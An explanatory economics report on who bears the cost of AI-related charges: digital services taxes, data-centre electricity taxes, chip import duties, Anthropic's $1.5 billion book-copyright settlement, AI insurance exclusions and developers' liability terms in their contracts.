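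The studies therefore disagree about how sellers and shoppers split the cost, but Amazon seems to have recovered most of the tax, though not any profit it lost on reduced sales. On that point the trade group's forecast was about right for Amazon, but it may not hold for advertising. *Global Spillovers of Taxation in the Online Advertising Market* (2020) found that higher corporate taxes on Facebook strongly affected local advertising prices, but there seems to be no comparable study of Google's surcharges.

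The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) accepts that some companies have passed on part of the cost of the tax. It says that the Treasury has no data suggesting a significant effect on online advertising, and that the market has grown considerably. This growth is weak evidence that the tax had little effect, as the review partly concedes, because online advertising would probably have grown without the tax too.

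### How far this carries over to AI

Amazon's delivery service is a better guide to AI than Google's advertising. Showing one more advertisement costs Google almost nothing, and EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* points out that such companies may bear more of a revenue tax themselves. A seller with no cost per sale earns the most profit at the price that brings in the most revenue, and a 3% tax on revenue does not change that price. Delivering a parcel or producing a token does cost money, so a 3% tax gives the seller a reason to charge more, as in the earlier monopoly examples. Amazon's sellers also resemble the software companies that build products on someone else's model, because both pay by use and have customers of their own.

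Competition between AI developers should increase pass-through, provided that the tax covers all of them. The leading developers could not pay it out of profits, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026). The British tax has an alternative calculation that reduces the amount owed on services with an operating margin below 2.5%, but Casar's bill would also charge companies that make losses.

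Easy switching limits price rises if customers can reach an untaxed seller. A business that leaves Amazon loses access to Amazon's shoppers, whereas a software company can often replace one AI model with another in days, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Open-weight models should therefore limit price rises most for simple work that they already do well. But digital services taxes also leave smaller platforms untaxed, and Google and Amazon still added their charges.

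Long fixed-price contracts delay price increases. Amazon could change its fees for every seller on a single date, but an AI company that has promised a large customer a fixed price for two years must bear the tax until the contract ends, unless the contract lets it add new taxes to the bill. Customers who pay list prices by the token don't have this protection.

Apple's App Store pricing is the closest comparison for monthly chatbot subscriptions. Apple kept prices unchanged where the tax was 2% or 3% and raised them in Turkey, where it was 7.5%. Amazon also kept the price of Prime unchanged when the taxes began. It changed the price in August 2022, in all five countries at once, including Germany, which had no such tax. Both cases suggest that a 3% tax would not change the price of a chatbot plan, at least for a while. But Apple could recover the money from developers, and a chatbot company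 has no equivalent group to charge.

If free chatbots come to depend on advertising, the tax could affect their users less directly. Kind, Schindler and Schjelderup, in *Taxing One Side Hurts the Other*, model a platform that sells devices to consumers and advertising to businesses. They show that a digital services tax can weaken price competition and leave consumers worse off, and may reduce the tax revenue of the country that imposes it.

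## Taxes on data-centre electricity and AI chips

A government can tax the electricity and chips that AI companies use instead of what they sell. Large models run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that also store email, bank records and websites. Electricity meters and customs forms already record these inputs, so the government doesn't have to decide what a token is worth. But the tax affects everyone who uses a data centre and, like a token tax on business customers, raises the cost of producing other things.

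### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia has more data centres than any other US state. Since July 1, 2026, it has charged their operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. The Virginia General Assembly created the tax in a budget item, *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). The tax lasts two years and also covers electricity generated on site. When several companies share a building, the one that holds the electricity account owes the tax.

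The supplier must show the tax as a separate line on the operator's bill, so the operator can easily charge its tenants the same amount. Tenants often already pay for their power under data-centre leases. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises customers as well as owners to check how the tax affects their contracts.

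Up to $600 million a year from the tax goes into Virginia's general fund, which legislators can spend on anything. The state refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches the limit when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Above that, the effective rate falls as use grows. If data centres used 66 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $726 million and get back $126 million, so the effective rate would be about 0.9 cents.

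### Chip duties and the China share

On January 14, 2026, President Trump ordered a 25% import duty on some advanced AI chips and products that contain them. Importers are legally responsible for paying it. The White House order, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, exempts chips for US data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, public bodies and most consumer and industrial uses. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, the data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country almost free of the duty in the first half of 2026. The full duty on them would have been about $36 billion.

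The main chips left to tax are those that enter the United States and leave again for China. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through American customs, where they incur the 25% duty. Customs normally refunds most of the duty on goods that leave the country again, but Trump's order rules this out, so the government in effect keeps a quarter of the value of each shipment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips are sent through the United States and taxed as imports.

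Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it made the deal, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50% of the company's China chip sales, and that he countered with 15% before they settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). In 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling weaker chips to China.

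The new arrangement has raised little so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, which would have brought in about $600 million if the duty applied to the full sale price. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said in November it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because China's government restricts their import. Trump's order reserves none of the revenue for AI safety.

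### The proposals in Congress

In August 2026, Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 10102, a bill for a national tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. LegiScan's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), does not distinguish AI from other computing, so a bank with a large data centre would pay too.

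Rep. Andrea Salinas's office, in *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), projects that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies taxed electricity use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated US data centres used in 2023. Data centres have grown quickly since then, so the tax would probably raise more.

The bill splits the money equally between public lands, affordable housing, the clean-up of hazardous waste, roads and public transport, and federal loan guarantees for energy projects. None of it goes to AI safety. The loan guarantees might even help data centres by supporting new power plants and transmission lines.

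Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants to tax the energy that data centres use. She gives no rate in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (Warren, 2026), but writes, "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". A flat charge per kilowatt-hour would also make larger sites pay more, so it is unclear whether she wants a higher rate for them. She would spend the money on health care, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. She also calls for rules against AI's worst harms, such as cyberattacks, but doesn't propose to fund them from the tax.

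Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from January 2027, would tax data centres' revenue instead of their electricity. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests a "low single-digit rate", legally owed by the operator. A company that runs its own models in its own data centre has no data-centre sales to tax, so for the largest companies the staff would calculate a minimum revenue from costs plus a profit margin. Smaller operators would get a discount for equipment installed before 2024. Wyden wants to use the money first to help people harmed by AI's economic effects, but the staff asked for other suggestions.

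Wyden released a draft bill in the autumn with three other Democratic senators, including Warren. The tax rate is still undecided but would be higher for data centres that serve the biggest cloud companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, proposes a tax of 10% of revenue. Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would charge each data centre the value of the tax breaks it gets from state and local governments. If Ohio gave a company a $10 million tax break, the company would owe the federal government $10 million, so the US Treasury would gain the money Ohio gave up. States would soon stop offering these tax breaks, which is presumably the aim.

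Wyden's draft would also deny data centres several tax breaks, including one that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) considers these parts more likely to pass than the new tax, since some Republicans support similar changes. A narrower proposal to deny AI data centres the equipment deduction would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, compared with a projected $17.6 billion from H.R. 10102. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

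### What the charges add to the cost of a chip

A chip that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so H.R. 10102 would charge about $88 a year for it. If the chip costs $30,000 and its owner writes it off over five years, the tax adds 1.5% to the yearly cost of $6,000. The table compares this with the other charges. Its figures for taxes on revenue are based on the owner renting the chip out at $2 an hour all year, and its figure for the import duty spreads the payment over five years.

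| Charge | Cost per chip per year | Share of the chip's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10102, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $88 | 1.5% |
| Virginia, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | $96 | 1.6% |
| Tax of 3% on revenue | $526 | 8.8% |
| Import duty of 25%, without the exemption | $1,500 | 25% |
| Gallego, 10% of revenue | $1,752 | 29% |

These are the amounts that the legal payer would owe if prices stayed the same. Cooling and other equipment would increase the electricity taxes somewhat. Even so, an operator that passed on all of the H.R. 10102 tax would raise its rental price from $2 an hour to about $2.01.

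Virginia's sales tax exemption still saves data centres more than the electricity tax costs them. Williams Mullen notes that the same budget kept the exemption for qualifying equipment. Sales tax in northern Virginia is 6%, so the exemption saves $1,800 on a $30,000 chip, or $360 a year over the chip's five-year life. The electricity tax on the chip is $96 a year.

An electricity tax gives operators only a weak reason to choose efficient chips and software. If power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1-cent tax raises the yearly power bill for this chip from about $700 to $788. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on reserved capacity would instead reward companies for steady and predictable demand, which is easier for the grid to handle. Neither tax gives developers a reason to make their models safer, since a carefully tested model uses as much power as a carelessly tested one.

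### Why scarcity matters

Wyden's staff write that their tax would be "primarily borne by" the companies behind the data-centre boom. The companies would owe the tax, but whether they bear it or pass it on to customers depends largely on how quickly the supply of computing power can grow.

Suppose chips are so scarce that customers pay $2 per chip-hour, although supplying one more chip-hour costs only $1.50, including a normal profit. A 3% tax on revenue takes 6 cents, and the owners bear all of it. They can't recover it by raising the price, because customers are already paying as much as the last available chip-hour is worth to them. They also have no reason to switch chips off, since the $1.94 they keep is still more than $1.50.

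A few years later, new factories and power lines have ended the shortage, and competition has pushed the price before tax down to $1.50. Nobody will build a data centre that earns less than $1.50 after tax, so the price with the tax settles at about $1.55, and customers bear the whole tax.

The shortage may not benefit the data centre's owner. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, which suggests that it collects much of what scarce chips are worth. If every data centre in its market were taxed, they would all have less to spend on chips, and Nvidia might have to lower its prices. When grid connections are scarce instead, the tax lowers the value of sites that already have one. Virginia's tax is unlikely to lower Nvidia's prices, because Nvidia can sell its chips in other states. The tax probably falls on the owners of existing buildings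 and land in Virginia, or on tenants whose leases make them pay it.

Michel (2026) argues in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a tax on revenue could take all of a data centre's profit. His model data centre has $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin, so it earns $33 million. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, other taxes already take 80% of profit, so nothing would be left. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the total would rise from 24% to 44% of profit.

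The arithmetic assumes that the operator can't raise its prices. That is realistic for an operator with long fixed-price contracts, and Michel is right that the least profitable operators would be hit hardest. But if the tax made new data centres unprofitable, companies would build fewer of them, computing power would stay scarce, and prices would rise until building was profitable again. The halt in construction that Michel fears would therefore eventually pass the tax on to customers. Under Wyden's discount for older equipment, a smaller operator with a data centre from before 2024 would owe little or nothing and could still charge the higher price.

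### Nvidia's margins after the duty

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, should have fallen if the company had borne much of the chip duty, but it rose. Nvidia reported a margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025, before the duty began (NVIDIA, 2025), and 75.0% for the first two quarters of its next financial year, from late January to July 2026.

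This is weak evidence of who would bear a duty that applied widely, because almost none of Nvidia's sales were subject to this one. Nvidia forecast a lower margin of 74% for the following quarter, but it assumed no sales of AI chips to China, and S&P Global (2026) notes that Nvidia's managers had warned about the rising cost of memory. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold to China was about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue it had forecast. If Nvidia had paid the whole duty on those sales itself, its margin would have fallen by roughly half a percentage point, a drop that changes in costs could easily hide.

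Nvidia does not publish what Chinese customers paid, so the split of the duty between Nvidia and its buyers has to be estimated from theory, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed demand curve. Suppose that an H200 costs Nvidia $5,000 to make and that its most profitable price without the duty is $20,000. With linear demand, a 25% duty on the sale price would raise the most profitable price to about $20,800, and Nvidia would bear 84% of the duty. With constant elasticity of demand, the price would rise to about $26,700, and the Chinese buyers would bear all of the duty.

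Huang's bargaining is weak evidence that Nvidia expected to bear a good part of the charge. A company that could pass all of it on would have less reason to argue a president down from 50%, though it would still lose some sales at the higher price. Chinese customers can also buy Huawei's chips, which limits what Nvidia can charge them.

### When households pay for data centres

Through electricity bills, the public can instead end up paying for the industry's growth. Faivre and Cen cite AEP Ohio, a power company that told residential customers to expect monthly bills about $27 higher from June 2025, or about $324 a year, partly because of demand from data centres. By comparison, sharing all the projected revenue from H.R. 10102 among American households would give each about $13.

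Data centres raise other people's bills partly by competing for a limited supply of power plants, which pushes up the price for everyone. Bills rose in Ohio after an auction in which PJM, the grid operator for Ohio, Virginia and all or part of 11 other states, bought promises that plants would be available when demand peaks. The price was more than nine times the price in the previous auction. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres, including some not yet built.

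The other way is through the cost of power lines and substations, which a power company builds for the demand it expects. If a data centre uses less electricity than it asked for, or never opens, the company can ask regulators to let it recover the cost from its other customers. If regulators agree, household bills go up even when households use no more electricity than before.

Ohio's regulator has set special prices and conditions, called a "data center tariff", to cover the cost of power lines. Large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Suppose a company reserves 100 megawatts, and the lines to serve it cost $10 million a year. If it uses only 40 megawatts and pays in proportion to its use, it covers $4 million and other customers pay the remaining $6 million. Under the Ohio rule, it pays $8.5 million and they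 pay $1.5 million.

The rule has probably reduced the risk to residents. AEP Ohio said afterwards that requests for new connections had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many companies had reserved capacity they did not expect to use. But no study seems to have measured the effect on household bills, and Faivre and Cen mention that critics see flaws in the protection. One gap is that power lines last for decades, so other customers could still have to pay for them after 12 years. A larger one is that AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, so the tariff doesn't address the price of power plants, which was the main cause of the $27 increase.

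Warren writes that electricity costs for families near large data centres have risen by as much as 267% in five years. The figure appears to come from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household's bill, so the bills will have risen by much less.

Virginia's tax doesn't return the money to electricity customers, and none of the federal tax proposals would. Other bills come closer. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make states consider a rule that data centres pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines they need, though states could reject it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*. In November 2026, the Senate passed a wider energy bill that is also meant to make data centres pay for grid upgrades, as WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in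 other countries* reports, but the House has yet to vote on it. The data centres would probably pass on some of the cost to their own customers, who at least use the data centres.

### Would data centres move abroad?

Opponents of these taxes warn that they will slow investment or push it overseas. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation makes this argument about the plans to remove the equipment deduction, saying that companies could still build abroad and serve American customers from there. Wyden's staff left open how to treat foreign data centres but decided to tax those in space.

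An electricity tax of about 1 cent gives data-centre companies little reason to move. Industrial power prices already differ by several cents between states, and a new site may wait years for a grid connection. If moving left a $30,000 chip idle for a month, its owner would lose $500, more than five years of the H.R. 10102 tax on that chip. Data-centre companies threatened to leave Virginia. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that the state's Senate Democrats bet they would stay, because other states were considering restrictions or bans. In the November elections, voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject, leaving companies with fewer places to go. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres for fear that they will go overseas, predicts that companies will build them in the United States without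 any subsidies. If he is right, a tax that takes back a small part of the subsidies shouldn't drive many away.

The objection is much stronger against a full chip duty. A company that put its chips in Canada instead of the United States would save $7,500 on each $30,000 chip. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade group behind the forecast that consumers would bear most of France's digital tax, estimated in June that ending the exemption for data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group also expected companies to cancel, delay or move elsewhere about $450 billion of planned capacity. The group represents companies that would pay the duty, and its $450 billion figure doesn't show how much capacity would move abroad rather than be cancelled or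 delayed. But it is plausible that the duty would push some capacity abroad, because it doesn't apply to chips that never enter the country.

The government seems to share the worry. The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a report on the data-centre chip market by July 1, to help him decide whether to change the duty, but had not published one by late August. Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback* describes plans for wider duties that could cover servers and laptops. But the new tariffs the administration proposed on more than a dozen countries in November again left out chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. Trump has also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, without giving details.

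## Anthropic's book settlement and where the money for AI lawsuits comes from

Unlike a tax, damages are due only after a court finds a company liable or the company settles. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the copyright owners of books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement did not concern AI safety, but it is the best documented case of an AI company paying a very large legal claim.

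### The claim and the settlement

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had copied millions of books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two collections that distribute books without permission. *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on books could be fair use, but that storing a library of pirated books was not protected. Fair use is an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

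That left Anthropic facing statutory damages, fixed amounts per work that an owner can claim without proving a loss. They run from $200 for an innocent mistake to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. With as many as 7 million books in dispute, the maximum came to about $1 trillion. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors, less than 2% of that amount. It said in a court filing that it felt "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

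The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains why Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved them. By then the list of eligible books had shrunk to 482,460, which still implied theoretical maximum damages of $72 billion. But the copyright owners could also have lost at trial or spent years on appeals. The judge counted possible changes in Anthropic's finances among the risks of continuing the case, so the settlement partly reflects doubt about whether the company could have paid more.

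| Where the $1.5 billion goes | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the books | $1,377.5 million | 91.8% |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million | 6.8% |
| Reserve for running the settlement | $18.2 million | 1.2% |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6 million | 0.2% |
| The three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 | less than 0.01% |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. The judge considered even the lower sum a windfall. She valued their time at $27.1 million, including work still to come, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward the risk they took and the result they achieved, which came to about $102 million. The reduction from $187.5 million left almost $200 more for the owners of each claimed book.

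The settlement is usually described as paying $3,000 a book before costs. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, after fees and expenses, goes to the people who claim, however many there are. By April 2026 they had claimed for 440,490 books, or 91.3% of the list. If all those claims are valid, each book will receive about $3,130 after costs, plus interest, because the money that would have gone to unclaimed books is slightly more than the fees and expenses.

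Authors often have to share their payment with their publishers. For most trade books the default is an even split, which gives the author about $1,560. Owners can use the split in their contract instead, and educational books always follow the contract. An author who has recovered all the rights keeps the whole payment.

Many copyright owners get nothing from the settlement because it covers only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time, usually before Anthropic downloaded them. Several Italian publishers and others asked the judge to widen the list, and she refused. Owners of excluded books can still sue. But US law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered in time, so they would have to prove an actual loss or that Anthropic profited from the copying. A lost sale of one $20 book is hardly worth a lawsuit,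 so in practice these owners bear their own losses.

### How Anthropic paid

The settlement lets Anthropic pay in four instalments. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists them as $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million each in September 2026 and September 2027. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports, citing the share-sale filing, that Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a current liability on June 30, 2026.

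A current liability is one that a company expects to pay within about a year, but the last instalment was not due for almost 15 months. The reason is probably a clause that can bring the date forward. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic made the first $450 million payment on August 19, and must make the last one by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner. If the November share offering qualified, the money is due in December 2026, and some of the new shareholders' cash might go to the authors. The earlier owners would still bear the cost, because the filing disclosed the debt and buyers could offer less for the shares to account for it.

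It is unclear whether insurers contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises an October 2025 *Financial Times* report, says Anthropic is using its own resources to "help fund" the settlement, which could mean that others are also paying. NDTV Profit's account of the filing mentions no insurance payment. Insurers could have argued for refusing to pay, since California law bars them from covering deliberate wrongdoing, which the plaintiffs alleged. That argument might not have succeeded, because a settlement leaves the allegation undecided.

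The burden looks very different depending on the date. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives the figures for 2025, and *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the company's cash at the end of June 2026.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
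| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 33% |
| Operating loss, 2025 | about $8 billion | 19% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | 9% |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $132 billion | 1% |

When Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement, its sales were running at about $5 billion a year, so the settlement equalled nearly four months of revenue, but a year later it equalled only eight days of revenue. Anthropic's cash earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026. Companies normally record a settlement as an expense once it is probable and they can estimate it, so most or all of the settlement was probably in the 2025 results, where it would make up about 12% of operating expenses.

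Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of how much cash it is losing. Of its $42 billion net loss for 2025, $34 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments, as did $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the right to exchange the notes for shares became more valuable too, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The same effect caused most of the third-quarter net loss, which Fortune reported as $23.3 billion, compared with an operating loss of only $567 million.

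### Why shareholders paid, and when customers would

The payment was for something Anthropic had already done, so, like any fixed cost, it gives the company no reason to change its prices. The loss falls on Anthropic's owners as of August 2025, including founders, staff with shares and earlier investors. It was less than 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation at the time. As with New York's fee, the US Treasury may share the cost through a tax deduction, which would be worth $315 million once Anthropic has enough profit to use it.

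A continuing licence is also a fixed cost if the developer pays the publisher a flat sum for an archive. If the developer pays a royalty on its sales instead, each sale costs it more. A 2% royalty has the same effect on prices as a 2% tax on revenue. In the earlier examples, where tokens cost $10 per million, it would raise the price by about 15 cents under competition and by 5 to 20 cents under a monopoly.

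Anthropic's settlement covers only what it did before August 25, 2025, and gives it no licence. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. For future books, it can negotiate licences or buy copies and scan them, which Alsup also treated as fair use. Buying all 482,460 books at $20 each would have cost under $10 million, so the settlement cost more than 150 times as much. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stop using pirate sites, but much less reason to pay authors for the right to train on their books, since Alsup found that a purchased copy was enough.

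The settlement doesn't release claims about what a model writes. Those claims would be closer to a tax on use, because the expected damages grow with the number of answers. NDTV Profit reports that Universal, Sony and Warner Chappell have made both these claims and claims about training. Anthropic also faces four copyright cases in Canada and lawsuits from some of the owners who opted out of the settlement. It says it will defend itself vigorously.

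### Did prices move?

Anthropic's published prices show no sign of a surcharge. In August 2025 its top model, Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Opus 4.5, which followed in November, cost $5 and $25. The mid-range Sonnet model stayed at $3 and $15 when Anthropic updated it in September. Only the price of the smallest model, Haiku, increased, from 80 cents and $4 to $1 and $5 in October, for a considerably more capable version.

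This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the cost of running models was also falling. A proper study would compare Anthropic's prices with those of rivals that had not settled, and there doesn't seem to be one. The Haiku increase is too small to recover much of the $1.5 billion, and a company trying to recover a legal bill would be unlikely to cut the price of its most expensive model by two-thirds.

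Anthropic's reliance on a few large customers would make a surcharge even harder. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic's monster IPO is coming. Here's what to know* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes investment researcher Trevor Noren, who says competition, especially from Chinese models, is weakening the company's pricing power.

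### Mistral's levy

The French developer Mistral has proposed replacing lawsuits over training data with a levy. Companies that sell AI models in Europe would pay a share of their revenue there into a fund for European culture. In return, they would be protected from legal claims over training on material available online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the case in the *Financial Times* in 2026.

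Customers would probably pay much more of this levy than of Anthropic's settlement, because it grows with sales and applies to every seller. Many European countries already add a similar charge to phones, discs and other storage devices to compensate artists whose work people copy for private use. Manufacturers and importers usually owe the charge, but the EU's highest court has accepted that they may pass it on to buyers in the price.

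The levy would be cheap insurance for developers. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a company would need $150 billion of European revenue to pay the $1.5 billion that Anthropic did. The levy would particularly suit smaller companies such as Mistral, which a claim of that size could destroy. Its cost would be predictable and would fall if sales did.

Authors would do worse under the levy than under the settlement. The settlement pays for each book that Anthropic copied, but a cultural fund pays for new work that its managers choose to support. A novelist whose books had trained every major model might receive nothing and lose the right to sue. The levy would at least provide something for people whose claims are too small or too hard to prove, such as the owners of books that Anthropic's settlement left out. It would not raise money for AI safety.

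### Insurers step back

A company with a large legal bill normally turns to its insurers. Most businesses hold a general liability policy, which covers injuries, property damage and some claims such as defamation. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so an insurer might have to pay for a chatbot's mistake without having charged for the risk.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion was the broadest and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a fault in one model that caused 10,000 losses at once.

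Exclusions became easier to adopt in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, released optional clauses for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one removes cover only for claims such as defamation. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, so the count doesn't show how many customers have one in their policies.

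Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap on a small scale. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, has offered cover of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, has offered up to $50 million. Prices are hard to compare because insurers quote them for each customer and seldom publish them. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model works, so an insurer could reject a claim involving one on that ground alone.

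For the largest developers, the shortage of cover matters more than its price. At an illustrative annual premium of 2% of the maximum payout, cover of $1.5 billion would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could easily afford that. But in its share-sale filing, quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. It adds that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Insurers' own behaviour supports the warning about a shortage of cover, although companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

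### Investors as insurers

The Decoder reports that in October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. It also reportedly discussed putting money in a captive, an insurance company that it would own.

Neither method spreads the cost beyond the company's owners. An ordinary insurer collects premiums from many businesses and pays for the few that have accidents. If OpenAI puts $1 billion in a captive and then loses a $1 billion lawsuit, its shareholders lose $1 billion, just as they would if the money had stayed in its bank account. Setting the money aside does help victims by ensuring that it is there. It also leaves the company with a direct reason to avoid accidents, because it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out.

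The protection is limited by the money available to pay claims. By June 2026 Anthropic held enough cash to pay the theoretical $72 billion maximum for the books on the settlement list, although a year earlier a tenth of that sum would have used up most of its latest fundraising. But it has also signed computing contracts worth up to $807 billion, according to the *New York Times*. A developer that looks rich can therefore still be unable to pay damages after a disaster, if customers leave while it still has to pay for its data centres.

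### What the contracts do

A deployer often stands between the developer and the victim, and the contract between the two companies determines which of them bears a loss. Developers' standard terms usually limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's consumer terms have set the limit at the greater of that amount and $100, so someone who has only used the free version could recover at most $100.

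Suppose an accounting firm pays a developer $60,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent makes an error that costs a client $2 million. If the firm's professional liability policy covers AI, its insurer pays most of this. If the policy excludes AI, the firm can recover no more than $60,000 from the developer and owes the other $1.94 million itself. A firm with only $500,000 in assets would go bankrupt, and the client would lose $1.44 million.

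The limit applies only to the customer that accepted it. The client never signed the developer's terms, so it can try to sue the developer directly, but it would have to show that the law makes the developer responsible. Suing the business that dealt with the client is much easier. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

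Copyright is the main exception to these limits. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend many of their paying business customers against copyright claims and to cover the resulting damages. This promise, called an indemnity, moves the cost back to the developer. Anthropic's version also covers claims about the data it used for training. Customers lose the protection if they deliberately try to produce infringing material or, usually, if their own changes to the output cause the problem. Free users generally get no indemnity.

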